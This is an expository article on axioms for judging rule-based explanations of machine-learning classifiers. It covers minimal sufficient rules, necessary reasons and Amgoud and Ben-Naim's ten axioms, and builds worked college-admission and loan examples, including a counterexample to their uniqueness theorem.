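# Axioms for judging rule-based explanations of machine-learning classifiers

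## What a rule-based explanation is and what an axiom asks of it

A machine-learning classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, for example loan applications into "approve" and "decline". A rule-based explanation accounts for an output with an if-then rule, such as "if the income is below a certain level and the applicant has no savings, then decline". Marques-Silva (2024) gives the general form in the lecture slides *Logic-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. The answer to "why this prediction?" is a rule "IF condition THEN class", and the explanation is the condition. Several methods produce such rules, and they can produce different rules for the same output. One way to judge the methods is to state exact properties that their rules ought to have, called axioms, and prove which methods satisfy them and which axioms can all hold at once.

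### Features, instances and classifiers

A feature is an attribute of the input with at least two possible values. A literal assigns one value to one feature, such as "W = 1". An instance gives every feature exactly one value, and the feature space is the set of all instances, including those that appear in no dataset. Two sets of literals clash when they give some feature different values, so that no instance matches both.

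A classifier here is a function $\kappa$ from the feature space to a set of classes. Two programs with the same output on every instance are the same classifier, even if one is a neural network and the other a decision tree. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Explainability* (2022), Amgoud and Ben-Naim also require that every class be assigned to at least one instance, which excludes classifiers that assign the same class to every instance.

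The standard small example comes from Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*. A college decides on applicants from four features, each with value 0 or 1: whether the applicant passed the entrance exam (E), is applying for the first time (F), has work experience (W) and has a high grade average (GPA). The classifier follows one formula:

$$\text{Admit} \iff E = 1 \text{ and } (F = 0 \text{ or } W = 1 \text{ or } GPA = 1).$$

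Of the sixteen instances, eight have E = 1, and all of these get Admit except the first-time applicant with no work experience and a low grade average. The other eight get Deny, so seven instances get Admit and nine get Deny.

An explainer is a function that takes a classifier and a question and returns a set of explanations, each of which is a set of literals. The question can be about one instance (why did Greg get Admit?) or about a whole class (what leads to Admit?). An answer about Greg may only use literals that are true of Greg, while an answer about the class isn't limited in this way and has to cover applicants who have little in common. Amgoud and Ben-Naim work with classes because they see explaining an instance as justifying its class, but most of the software explains instances.

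An explainer may return an empty set of explanations, which means it gives no explanation. This differs from returning the empty explanation, a rule with no conditions that every instance matches.

### Sufficient rules and minimal sufficient rules

A set of literals $R$ is a sufficient rule for class $c$ when every instance that matches it gets that class:

$$\text{for every instance } x:\quad R \subseteq x \;\Rightarrow\; \kappa(x) = c.$$

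$R$ also cannot give the same feature two different values. Otherwise, {E = 0, E = 1} would be sufficient for any prediction, because no input matches it.

Sufficient rules are easy to find. Greg passed the exam, has applied before, has work experience and has a low grade average. Together, these four facts form a sufficient rule for Admit, because only one instance matches them and that instance gets Admit. But this rule is a poor explanation because it doesn't show which facts mattered. A sufficient rule is minimal if removing any one of its literals makes it insufficient.

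For the admission classifier a short argument finds all of them. Take any sufficient rule for Admit. It must contain E = 1, or else some matching instance has E = 0 and gets Deny. It must also contain at least one of F = 0, W = 1 and GPA = 1, or else it matches an applicant with F = 1, W = 0 and GPA = 0, who gets Deny as well. E = 1 together with any one of the three is already enough. The minimal sufficient rules for Admit are therefore

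- {E = 1, F = 0}
- {E = 1, W = 1}
- {E = 1, GPA = 1}

For Deny, a rule that contains E = 0 needs nothing else. A rule without E = 0 matches some applicants who passed the exam, and these all get Deny only if the rule fixes F = 1, W = 0 and GPA = 0. With those three fixed, the exam result makes no difference. That gives two minimal sufficient rules:

- {E = 0}
- {F = 1, W = 0, GPA = 0}

An instance's minimal sufficient rules are the rules on its class's list that it matches. Greg matches {E = 1, F = 0} and {E = 1, W = 1}. Susan, a first-time applicant who passed the exam and has a high grade average but no work experience, matches only {E = 1, GPA = 1}. Darwiche and Hirth conclude that the classifier admitted Greg and Susan for different reasons.

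These lists are easy to get wrong if they are copied from the way a classifier is written. Amgoud and Ben-Naim present the same classifier as five if-then rules, one of which is "if E = 1, F = 1 and W = 1, then Admit", and they mistakenly write that the minimal reasons are the conditions of those rules. F = 1 is superfluous in the rule just quoted, because an applicant with E = 1 and W = 1 gets Admit whatever the value of F. The rule includes F = 1 only because an earlier rule already covers F = 0. The same problem occurs with decision trees, which reach a class through a series of tests. *Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2022) cites experiments from 2020 in which, for many learned trees, more than 80% of the paths from first test to class contained tests that the class did not depend on.

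Finding one minimal sufficient rule for an instance takes a single pass. Start with all the literals of the instance and go through them in any order, dropping each one if what remains is still sufficient. For Greg, in the order E, F, W, GPA:

1. Without E = 1, the remaining literals match an applicant who failed the exam. Keep it.
2. Without F = 0, the set {E = 1, W = 1, GPA = 0} is still sufficient. Drop it.
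3. Without W = 1, the set {E = 1, GPA = 0} matches a first-time applicant with no work experience, who gets Deny. Keep it.
4. Without GPA = 0, the set {E = 1, W = 1} is still sufficient. Drop it.

The result is {E = 1, W = 1}. If W had come before F, the result would have been {E = 1, F = 0}. One pass is enough because a sufficient rule stays sufficient when more literals of the instance are added, so a literal that is indispensable in a larger set is also indispensable in every smaller set that remains later. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev trace the procedure to work on over-constrained problems in the early 1990s, and mention authors who find it implicit in John Stuart Mill's writing of 1843.

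### From prime implicants to explanations

Logicians studied minimal sufficient rules, as prime implicants, long before they were used to explain classifiers. An implicant of a Boolean formula is a combination of literals that makes the formula true whatever values the other variables take. It is prime if removing any literal stops it from being an implicant. Archie Blake showed in the 1930s that every formula can be written in a standard form that joins all its prime implicants with "or". Willard Quine rediscovered prime implicants in the 1950s while looking for ways to simplify formulas, and Edward McCluskey turned his method into a standard procedure in 1956. If the formula describes the instances that get Admit, its prime implicants are exactly the minimal sufficient rules for Admit.

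Shih, Choi and Darwiche brought prime implicants to machine learning in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018). They started from classifiers that compute a probability and compare it with a threshold. They compiled such a classifier into a decision diagram, a chart of yes/no tests that gives the same output as the classifier on every instance, and computed the prime implicants from the diagram. Their "PI-explanation" is a minimal part of the instance that makes all other features irrelevant to the decision. Minimal means that no literal can be removed, not that the explanation has the fewest literals possible. Their own admission example has the same four features but a different classifier. In it, the applicant with the value 1 on every feature has three PI-explanations: {W = 1, GPA = 1}, {W = 1, F = 1, E = 1} and {F = 1, E = 1, GPA = 1}. All three are minimal,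 although the first has two literals and the others have three.

A compiled diagram can grow exponentially with the number of features, so Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, did without compilation. They wrote the model as a set of constraints and used a solver to check, for each literal in turn, whether the remaining literals still forced the class. The method works for any model that can be encoded this way, and they demonstrated it on neural networks. Finding a minimal rule takes one solver call per literal. Finding a rule with the fewest possible literals can take exponentially many calls, which is why most of the literature uses minimal rules. The name "abductive explanation" comes from abduction, which is reasoning from an observation back to hypotheses that would entail it. Here the observation is the class,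 and the hypotheses are the literals of the instance.

Darwiche and Hirth renamed the notion "sufficient reason" and proved that every decision has at least one. The proof uses Blake's standard form, which lists the prime implicants of the formula for a class. An instance makes the formula for its class true, so it makes at least one of the listed prime implicants true, and that prime implicant is part of the instance. They also proved that two instances with the same sufficient reason have the same class, because a rule that some instance matches cannot guarantee two classes at once.

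The terminology is still inconsistent. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026) note in *EXPLAINER* that some papers use "sufficient reason" for the minimal notion and others use it for any sufficient rule, so readers have to check each paper's definition.

| Notion | Names in the literature |
|---|---|
| Sufficient rule | weak abductive explanation; sufficient reason (in some papers) |
| Minimal sufficient rule | PI-explanation (Shih and colleagues); abductive explanation (Ignatiev and colleagues); sufficient reason (Darwiche and Hirth); prime implicant; minimal sufficient reason |
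| Sufficient rule with the fewest literals | minimum abductive explanation; cardinality-minimal explanation |
| Two sets of literals that clash | sets whose union is inconsistent; sets that "break" each other |

### Axioms and the theorems about them

Each axiom in this field is a property that an explainer has if its answers meet a given condition for every classifier and every question. The axiom called Success, for instance, requires at least one explanation for every question, so an explainer that leaves even one question unanswered violates it. The explainer that returns all minimal sufficient rules of an instance satisfies Success, as Darwiche and Hirth prove in their first result.

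Amgoud and Ben-Naim proposed ten of these axioms as properties that a reasonable explainer "could satisfy", and some of the ten conflict with each other. Calling these properties axioms does not make them true or even desirable, but we can work out mathematically what follows from accepting them.

An impossibility result is a proof that no explainer satisfies all the axioms on some list. Such a proof can be very short. Since each axiom applies to every classifier, it is enough to find one classifier and one question for which no answer satisfies them all. Suppose that an explainer for the admission classifier must always return something, may never return the empty explanation, and may use only literals shared by every instance of the class. One applicant who gets Deny has E = 0, F = 0, W = 1, GPA = 1, and another has E = 1, F = 1, W = 0, GPA = 0. They differ on every feature, so no literal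 belongs to all instances of Deny, and there is nothing the explainer can return. A better algorithm or more computing power would not help. For Admit, {E = 1} meets all three requirements, but the impossibility remains because the axioms must hold for Deny as well.

Such a result shows that no explainer can satisfy all the axioms on every classifier. An explainer might still satisfy them on a narrower family, such as classifiers in which every class has a shared literal. Showing that axioms are compatible takes more work than showing that they conflict, because it requires defining an explainer and proving that it satisfies each axiom on every possible classifier.

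A representation theorem states that a particular explainer, or family of explainers, satisfies a given list of axioms and that no other explainer does. Amgoud and Ben-Naim proved one for the explainer that returns exactly the minimal sufficient rules of a class, showing that it is the only explainer that satisfies a particular four of their ten axioms. Anyone who accepts those four must therefore accept the explainer, so anyone who dislikes what it returns has to say which of the four to give up. The most useful thing about the method seems to be that it turns a vague dissatisfaction with some explanations into a disagreement about a particular axiom.

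Most comparisons of explainers instead run them on a selection of datasets and models and average some score, so the result holds only for that selection. Amgoud and Ben-Naim object that methods with good scores have still given bad explanations. Their examples are LIME and Anchors, two well-known methods that work from a sample of inputs. Both had done well on the usual metrics before Narodytska and colleagues found counter-intuitive results from them in 2019. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev illustrate this kind of failure with an invented case. Bessie's bank approves her loan and declines her friend Clive's, but gives both the same explanation, an age between 30 and 45 and an income between 50,000 and 70,000. Darwiche and Hirth's second result rules this out for sufficient rules, but it can happen with explainers that only sample the model's behaviour. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev cite experiments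 from 2019 and 2020 which found that explanations also fitted inputs of another class, at rates of up to 99.7% for some datasets and models.

That percentage could only come from counting cases. A proof that an explainer violates an axiom needs only one bad case, which may be a contrived classifier that nobody would build, so it doesn't show how often the problem arises in practice.

User studies instead measure what people do with the explanations they get. Shih and colleagues took a classifier that predicts the party of a member of the US House of Representatives from 16 votes. For one Republican, they found 30 minimal sufficient rules (sufficient rules with no superfluous literal), and the two shortest each fix nine of the 16 votes. Experiments with people are needed to find out whether anyone can keep a nine-vote rule in mind or would know which of the 30 to ask for.

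## Ten axioms for explaining a class

Amgoud and Ben-Naim's ten axioms are conditions on explainers that take a classifier and one of its classes and return reasons for that class. Earlier versions of some axioms appeared in the seminar *Explaining Black-Box Classifiers*, where Amgoud (2021) listed seven properties, some with formulas and others only in words. One property was that "compatible explanations should concern compatible predictions". The 2022 axioms are all stated exactly. Let $\kappa$ be the classifier, let $c$ and $d$ be classes, and let $\Phi(c)$ be the set of explanations that the explainer $\Phi$ returns for class $c$.

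### Relevant and core literals

Four of the axioms depend on how a literal bears on a class. A literal is relevant to a class if changing it can take an instance out of the class. More exactly, $\ell$ is relevant to $c$ if there are two instances $x$ and $y$ that differ only on the feature of $\ell$, where $x$ contains $\ell$ and has class $c$, and $y$ has another class. A literal is core to a class if every instance of the class contains it:

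$$\ell \text{ is core to } c \iff \text{for every instance } x:\ \kappa(x) = c \Rightarrow \ell \in x.$$

The admission classifier admits applicants with E = 1 and at least one of F = 0, W = 1 and GPA = 1. E = 1 is core to Admit, because nobody gets in without passing the exam. GPA = 1 is relevant to Admit, because a first-time applicant who passed the exam but has no work experience gets in only with a high grade average. It isn't core, because Greg got in with a low one. F = 0 and W = 1 are also relevant but not core. F = 1 isn't relevant to Admit, even though the feature F matters, because changing F from 1 to 0 never turns an admission into a rejection.

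The literals relevant to Deny are the opposite ones: E = 0, F = 1, W = 0 and GPA = 0. None of them is core, because the denied applicants have no literal in common.

Every core literal is also relevant. If we change the value of its feature in any instance of the class, the new instance lacks that literal, so it must belong to another class.

### The ten conditions

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
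|---|---|---|
| Success | Every class gets at least one explanation | $\Phi(c) \neq \emptyset$ |
| Explainability | No explanation is empty | $\emptyset \notin \Phi(c)$ |
| Irreducibility | Dropping any literal from an explanation lets in an instance of another class | for all $R \in \Phi(c)$ and $\ell \in R$, some $x$ has $R \setminus \{\ell\} \subseteq x$ and $\kappa(x) \neq c$ |
| Feasibility | At least one instance of the class matches each explanation | for all $R \in \Phi(c)$, some $x$ has $R \subseteq x$ and $\kappa(x) = c$ |
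| Representativity | Every instance of the class matches some explanation | for all $x$ with $\kappa(x) = c$, some $R \in \Phi(c)$ has $R \subseteq x$ |
| Relevance | Explanations contain only relevant literals | if $\ell \in R \in \Phi(c)$, then $\ell$ is relevant to $c$ |
| Coreness | Explanations contain only core literals | if $\ell \in R \in \Phi(c)$, then $\ell$ is core to $c$ |
| Exhaustivity | Every relevant literal appears in some explanation | if $\ell$ is relevant to $c$, then $\ell \in R$ for some $R \in \Phi(c)$ |
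| Core Completeness | Every core literal appears in some explanation | if $\ell$ is core to $c$, then $\ell \in R$ for some $R \in \Phi(c)$ |
| Coherence | Explanations for different classes clash | if $c \neq d$, $R \in \Phi(c)$ and $S \in \Phi(d)$, then $R$ and $S$ clash |

The minimal sufficient rules of the admission classifier are {E = 1, F = 0}, {E = 1, W = 1} and {E = 1, GPA = 1} for Admit, and {E = 0} and {F = 1, W = 0, GPA = 0} for Deny. An explainer that returns these five rules satisfies Success and Explainability, because both classes get explanations and no explanation is empty.

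It also satisfies Feasibility, because each rule matches some applicants of the right class. {E = 0} would fail as an explanation for Admit, since nobody who failed the exam is admitted. But Feasibility is a weak condition. {F = 1} would pass as an explanation for Admit, because three of the seven admitted applicants are first-time applicants.

Representativity also holds, and it requires all three Admit rules. Each matches four admitted applicants, including one whom neither of the others matches. For example, an applicant who passed the exam and has applied before, but has no work experience and a low grade average, matches only {E = 1, F = 0}. Representativity also requires both Deny rules, because {E = 0} matches eight of the nine denied applicants and the ninth matches only {F = 1, W = 0, GPA = 0}.

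The rule {E = 1, F = 0} satisfies Irreducibility because neither literal can be removed. Without F = 0, the rule matches the one applicant who passed the exam and still got Deny. Without E = 1, it matches applicants who failed the exam. The other four rules pass in the same way. {E = 1, W = 1, GPA = 1} fails Irreducibility as an explanation for Admit because GPA = 1 can be removed. It satisfies Relevance, since all three literals are relevant to Admit, so the two axioms are different. {E = 1, F = 1, W = 1}, the condition of one of Amgoud and Ben-Naim's if-then rules, fails both axioms.

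Irreducibility ensures that a sufficient rule is minimal, but it does not require a rule to be sufficient. A rule that matches an instance of another class still matches it after losing a literal, so insufficient rules pass automatically. For example, {E = 0} passes Irreducibility as an explanation for Admit.

Exhaustivity holds for the five rules because E = 1, F = 0, W = 1 and GPA = 1 appear in the explanations for Admit, and their opposites appear in those for Deny. Core Completeness holds because Admit's core literal, E = 1, appears in its explanations, and Deny has no core literals. Coreness fails because F = 0 appears for Admit but is not core.

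The remaining axiom, Coherence, covers six pairs of rules. Every Admit rule clashes with {E = 0} on E, and with {F = 1, W = 0, GPA = 0} on the Admit rule's own second literal. Suppose an explainer instead returned {F = 0} for Admit and {E = 0} for Deny, which don't clash. Jackie, another of Darwiche and Hirth's applicants, has applied before and failed the exam, so she matches both rules and has reasons for two contradictory predictions.

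The five rules therefore satisfy every axiom except Coreness. Amgoud and Ben-Naim state that the explainer returning all minimal sufficient rules satisfies these nine axioms on every classifier.

### Coherence and sufficiency

A short proof shows that any explainer that satisfies Feasibility, Representativity and Coherence returns only sufficient rules, even though sufficiency does not appear in any of the ten axioms.

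Let $R$ be an explanation for class $c$. Suppose some instance $y$ matches $R$ but has another class $d$. By Representativity, $\Phi(d)$ contains an explanation $S$ that $y$ also matches. So $y$ contains all the literals of both $R$ and $S$. Since $y$ has only one value for each feature, $R$ and $S$ don't clash, which contradicts Coherence. Therefore every instance that matches $R$ has class $c$.

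Feasibility plays a small part by excluding explanations that give one feature two values, such as {E = 0, E = 1}. Coherence can't exclude such a set because it clashes with every explanation. Representativity is needed for the class that $R$ does not explain. If an explainer returned the empty explanation for Admit and nothing for Deny, it would satisfy Feasibility, and also Coherence because there would be no pair of explanations to compare. But the empty explanation isn't sufficient for Admit. *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui, 2024) uses the same argument for explanations of single instances, with Success in place of Representativity.

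Conversely, an explainer satisfies all three axioms if it returns only sufficient rules, and enough of them that every instance of a class matches at least one. Representativity holds by assumption. Feasibility holds because a sufficient rule gives no feature two values, so we can extend it to a full instance, and that instance has the right class. Coherence holds because if a rule sufficient for $c$ didn't clash with a rule sufficient for a different class $d$, some instance would match both and have two classes, which is impossible. Amgoud and Ben-Naim call these explainers sufficiency explainers, and the three axioms characterise exactly this family.

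The explanations of a sufficiency explainer are enough to reproduce the classifier. Every instance matches explanations of only one class, so we can predict its class by finding any explanation it matches. Amgoud and Ben-Naim give this as a purpose of Representativity, but Representativity alone doesn't guarantee it. An explainer that returns the empty explanation for every class satisfies Representativity, but we can't use its explanations to predict an instance's class.

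Several other axioms follow from these three:

- Success follows because every class has an instance, and that instance has to match some explanation.
- Explainability follows because the empty explanation matches every instance, so it would be sufficient only if the classifier had a single class.
- Exhaustivity takes one more step. Let $\ell$ be relevant to $c$. Then there is an instance $x$ of class $c$ that contains $\ell$, and an instance $y$ of another class that differs from $x$ only on the feature of $\ell$. By Representativity, $x$ matches some explanation $R$ for $c$. If $R$ didn't contain $\ell$, then $y$ would match $R$ too and would have class $c$. So $R$ contains $\ell$.
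- Core Completeness follows from Exhaustivity, since core literals are relevant.

If we add Irreducibility, we also get Relevance. Suppose we remove a literal $\ell$ from an explanation $R$ for $c$. By Irreducibility, some instance of another class matches the remaining literals. This instance doesn't contain $\ell$, or it would match $R$ and have class $c$. If we change only its value on the feature in $\ell$ so that it contains $\ell$, it matches $R$ and has class $c$. This single change moves the instance into class $c$, so $\ell$ is relevant to $c$.

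Irreducibility, Feasibility, Representativity and Coherence therefore imply five of the other six axioms. The exception is Coreness.

### Why Coreness conflicts with other axioms

Coreness and Exhaustivity are incompatible. For Admit, Exhaustivity requires W = 1 to appear in some explanation because it is relevant, but Coreness excludes it because it isn't core. The same conflict arises for any class with a relevant literal that isn't core.

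When there are two classes and every feature has two values, the two axioms are compatible only on classifiers that depend on one feature. If all the literals relevant to a class are core, then changing any other feature never takes an instance out of the class, so the class consists of exactly the instances that contain all its core literals. Two such classes can divide the feature space only if each has a single core literal and the two literals are opposite values of the same feature.

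Coreness also conflicts with Success and Explainability taken together. This is the impossibility already shown with Deny, which has no core literals.

Any two of these three axioms can hold together, and each pair leads to a different kind of explainer. If we drop Coreness, we can return the minimal sufficient rules. If we drop Explainability, we can return the empty explanation for Deny, which means that denied applicants have nothing in common. If we drop Success, we can return no explanation at all for Deny. The last two kinds of explainer give necessary reasons.

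### Sufficient and necessary reasons for a class

A set of literals $R$ is a necessary reason for class $c$ if every instance of the class contains it. The implication runs in the opposite direction from the one for sufficient rules:

$$\text{sufficient: } R \subseteq x \Rightarrow \kappa(x) = c \qquad\qquad \text{necessary: } \kappa(x) = c \Rightarrow R \subseteq x$$

Amgoud and Ben-Naim describe necessary reasons as counterfactual, because an instance that lacks any part of $R$ can't have class $c$. {E = 1} is necessary for Admit but not sufficient, since one applicant who passed the exam got Deny. Adding work experience gives {E = 1, W = 1}, which is sufficient but no longer necessary, since Susan got in without it. An applicant can use necessary reasons to learn which requirements they can't skip, and sufficient reasons to learn what would guarantee admission.

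The necessary reasons for a class are exactly the sets that contain only core literals, including the empty set. Amgoud and Ben-Naim define three explainers from them. The first returns all necessary reasons, the second only the smallest ones that aren't empty, and the third only the largest one. For Admit, the first returns the empty set and {E = 1}, and the other two return {E = 1}. A stricter college makes the difference clearer. Suppose it requires both the exam and work experience, and also requires either a previous application or a high grade average. Then

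- the first explainer returns the empty set, {E = 1}, {W = 1} and {E = 1, W = 1};
- the second returns {E = 1} and {W = 1};
- the third returns {E = 1, W = 1}.

For Deny at the original college, the first and third return just the empty set and the second returns nothing.

Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro (2025) give several uses for necessary reasons in *On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification*. A necessary reason gives a condition that people must meet to be in the class, so anyone who wants to avoid the class can do so by violating it. It can also reveal bias, such as when being male is necessary for getting a loan. Calautti et al. prefer the strongest condition, the one that the fewest instances satisfy, because it is the most informative about the class. If explanations consist of plain literals, this preference favours the third explainer.

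Since many classes have no core literals, Calautti and colleagues also allow conditions that compare two features. For example, a class that contains exactly the instances in which two features have the same value has no core literal, but "the two features are equal" is a necessary condition for it. Such comparisons wouldn't help with Deny, because the applicants who failed the exam have every combination of the other features, so no comparison holds for all of them. Also allowing "or" would make it possible to describe any class exactly, but the descriptions could be exponentially long.

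The difficulty of checking a necessary reason depends on the model. A perceptron adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. One can test whether a literal is core to a class by giving its feature the other value and every other feature the value most favourable to the class. If the resulting instance doesn't get the class, the literal is core. For neural networks with several layers, Calautti and colleagues prove that checking a necessary reason is co-NP-complete, which means it is as hard as showing that a logical formula has no solution.

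The term "necessary reason" has other meanings when the question is about one instance. Darwiche and Hirth call a literal necessary for a decision if it appears in every minimal sufficient rule that the instance matches. Susan matches only {E = 1, GPA = 1}, so her high grade average is necessary for her admission, although it isn't core to Admit. In *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022), the necessary reasons for a decision correspond to contrastive explanations, which identify changes that would give another class. Greg got in because he passed the exam and has either applied before or worked. To change his result, we could change either E or both F and W.

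Amgoud and Ben-Naim leave contrastive explanations of classes out of their framework, on the grounds that they represent the same concept as minimal sufficient rules. Amgoud's seminar illustrates this. An argument against a class is a minimal set of literals that guarantees some other class. With only two classes, the arguments against Admit are the minimal sufficient rules for Deny. Amgoud proves that the minimal sufficient rules for a class are exactly the minimal sets that clash with every argument against it, excluding sets that give one feature two values. To clash with {E = 0}, a set needs E = 1. To clash with {F = 1, W = 0, GPA = 0}, it needs F = 0, W = 1 or GPA = 1. This gives the three rules for Admit again, so the rules for either class are enough to work out the rules for the other. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) presents a similar result relating minimal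 rules to counterexamples.

### Six explainers compared

Amgoud and Ben-Naim compare two explainers that use sufficient rules, the three that use necessary reasons, and one that works from a sample. In the table, "no" means that the explainer violates the axiom on at least one classifier.

| Axiom | All sufficient rules | All minimal sufficient rules | All necessary reasons | Smallest non-empty necessary reasons | Largest necessary reason | Minimal rules from a sample |
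|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Explainability | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Irreducibility | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Feasibility | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representativity | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Relevance | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Coreness | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Exhaustivity | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
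| Core Completeness | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Coherence | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |

The explainer that returns all sufficient rules includes every minimal rule and every version of it with extra conditions. For the admission classifier, it returns 19 rules for Admit and 29 for Deny, while the minimal-rule explainer returns three and two. The extra conditions also make it fail Irreducibility and Relevance.

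The necessary-reason explainers fail Coherence because they aren't designed to separate the classes. The one that returns all necessary reasons gives the empty set for Deny, and the empty set clashes with nothing. The one that returns only the smallest non-empty reasons can fail only when there are at least three classes. With two classes, if a core literal of one didn't clash with a core literal of the other, some instance would lack both literals and so could belong to neither class. With three classes, such an instance can belong to the third. For example, suppose there are two features $A$ and $B$. The first class contains only the instance with $A = 1, B = 0$, the second contains only the instance with $A = 0, B = 0$, and the third contains the other two. The explainer returns {A = 1} among the reasons for the first class and {B = 0} among those for the second, and these don't clash.

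The table also shows that counting satisfied axioms is a poor way to rank explainers. The explainers in the third and fifth columns each satisfy seven axioms, as does the one that returns all sufficient rules, but those two answer a different question from the third. Amgoud and Cooper (2026) later proposed separate axioms for necessary reasons in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*.

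The explainer in the last column is a simplified model of Anchors and LIME. It computes minimal sufficient rules as if its sample, which must contain at least one instance of each class, were the whole feature space. It returns every minimal set of literals that matches at least one sampled instance of the class and none of any other class.

Suppose a sample contains only Susan, who got Admit, and Jackie, who got Deny. They differ on all four features, so any single literal is enough to tell them apart, and the explainer returns {E = 1}, {F = 1}, {W = 0} and {GPA = 1} for Admit. This violates Relevance because being a first-time applicant and having no work experience are given as reasons for admission, though neither helps any applicant get in. Exhaustivity fails because F = 0 and W = 1 are missing. Coherence also fails because the explanations for Deny include {E = 0}, which doesn't conflict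 with {F = 1}, an explanation for Admit.

Amgoud and Ben-Naim state that the sample-based explainer violates six axioms whatever the sample. This is slightly too broad, because their definition allows a sample that contains every instance, and with that sample the explainer returns the ordinary minimal sufficient rules and satisfies nine axioms. The result is meant for samples that omit some instances, which introduce conflicts of their own. It applies to Anchors and LIME only by analogy, because both explain single instances rather than classes.

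### The uniqueness theorem and a counterexample

Amgoud and Ben-Naim's Theorem 6 states that the explainer that returns all minimal sufficient rules is the only one that satisfies Irreducibility, Feasibility, Representativity and Coherence. The paper gives no proof. That explainer does satisfy all four axioms, but it is not the only one that does.

Consider a lender with three yes/no features. $A = 1$ means that the applicant is over 25, $B = 1$ that the applicant has a good credit record, and $C = 1$ that somebody has agreed to guarantee the loan. The lender looks at the credit record of applicants over 25 and asks the others for a guarantor:

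$$\text{Approve} \iff (A = 1 \text{ and } B = 1) \text{ or } (A = 0 \text{ and } C = 1).$$

| A | B | C | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Approve |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Approve |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Decline |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Decline |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Approve |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Decline |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Approve |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Decline |

Approve has three minimal sufficient rules. Two of them, {A = 1, B = 1} and {A = 0, C = 1}, come directly from the formula. The third is {B = 1, C = 1}, because somebody with a good record and a guarantor gets the loan at any age. The minimal sufficient rules for Decline are {A = 1, B = 0}, {A = 0, C = 0} and {B = 0, C = 0}.

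We now define an explainer that returns all minimal sufficient rules for every class of every classifier, except that for Approve in this classifier it returns only {A = 1, B = 1} and {A = 0, C = 1}. We only need to check the axioms for this classifier, since the explainer's other outputs are the same as before.

- **Irreducibility.** Without A = 1, the first rule matches the declined applicant with values 0, 1, 0. Without B = 1, it matches 1, 0, 0. Without A = 0, the second rule matches 1, 0, 1, and without C = 1 it matches 0, 0, 0. All four of these applicants get Decline.
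- **Feasibility.** The approved applicant 1, 1, 0 matches the first rule, and 0, 0, 1 matches the second.
- **Representativity.** The approved applicants 1, 1, 1 and 1, 1, 0 match the first rule. The other two, 0, 1, 1 and 0, 0, 1, match the second.
- **Coherence.** {A = 1, B = 1} clashes with {A = 1, B = 0} and {B = 0, C = 0} on B, and with {A = 0, C = 0} on A. {A = 0, C = 1} clashes with {A = 1, B = 0} on A, and with the other two on C.

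All four axioms hold, but the explainer omits a minimal sufficient rule. Exhaustivity also holds, because the two rules contain every literal relevant to Approve (A = 1, A = 0, B = 1 and C = 1). This explainer satisfies the same nine axioms as the one that returns every minimal sufficient rule, so none of the ten axioms distinguishes them. A person can therefore accept all four axioms in the theorem and still reject the explainer that it singles out.

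The admission classifier hides the problem because each of its minimal sufficient rules is the only one that some applicant matches, so dropping any of them would violate Representativity. Other classifiers show it in a more extreme form. Suppose that a committee of three people, Ann, Bob and Cem, votes yes or no, and the class is Split when they don't all vote the same way. There are six minimal sufficient rules for Split, each of which says that one particular member voted yes and another voted no. One explainer could return

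- Ann yes and Bob no; Bob yes and Cem no; Cem yes and Ann no.

Another could return the other three:

- Bob yes and Ann no; Cem yes and Bob no; Ann yes and Cem no.

Every split vote matches at least one rule on each list. Both explainers can satisfy nine axioms on every classifier, yet they share no explanation of Split.

What does follow from the four axioms is weaker. An explainer satisfies them if and only if, for every classifier and every class $c$,

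1. every explanation in $\Phi(c)$ is a minimal sufficient rule for $c$, and
2. every instance of $c$ matches at least one explanation in $\Phi(c)$.

Feasibility, Representativity and Coherence make every explanation sufficient, as shown above, and Irreducibility then makes it minimal. The second condition, that the explanations cover the class, is Representativity itself. Conversely, any set of minimal sufficient rules that covers the class satisfies all four axioms. Coherence does not restrict the choice of rules, because sufficient rules for different classes always conflict.

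Logicians already call such a choice a prime implicant cover, which is a set of prime implicants that gives back the original formula when joined with "or". Darwiche and Hirth explain that people introduced covers because the full set of prime implicants can be very large, but they warn against using covers for explanations. Their example is the lender's formula with different letters. An algorithm that computes a cover may never find the redundant rule, so it may miss some of the reasons for a decision.

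A missing reason can lead to a wrong conclusion about discrimination. Darwiche and Hirth call a decision biased if changing only protected features, such as age, would change it. They prove that a decision is biased exactly when each of its minimal sufficient rules contains a protected feature. For example, an applicant over 25 with a good record and a guarantor satisfies the rule {B = 1, C = 1}. This rule doesn't mention age, so the approval is unbiased, and the applicant would also have got the loan at 20. But the explainer that omits this rule gives only {A = 1, B = 1}. Anyone who applied the test to its output would wrongly conclude that the approval depended on age.

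To restore uniqueness we need another axiom, which we can call Minimal Completeness:

$$\text{if } R \text{ is a minimal sufficient rule for } c, \text{ then } R \in \Phi(c).$$

The axiom has to be about minimal rules, because an axiom that required every sufficient rule would also require {E = 1, F = 0, GPA = 1} for Admit, which violates Irreducibility. Amgoud and colleagues prove the corresponding conflict for explanations of instances. Their theorem about minimal rules avoids the mistake of 2022, since it states only that an explainer's answers are among the minimal rules, not that they include all of them.

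Minimal Completeness makes Representativity redundant, because every instance matches at least one minimal sufficient rule for its class. Only the explainer that returns all minimal sufficient rules satisfies Irreducibility, Feasibility, Coherence and Minimal Completeness together. This repaired theorem is less surprising than the published one, since the new axiom already contains half of the conclusion.

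## Explaining from a sample of data: short rules against rules that never contradict

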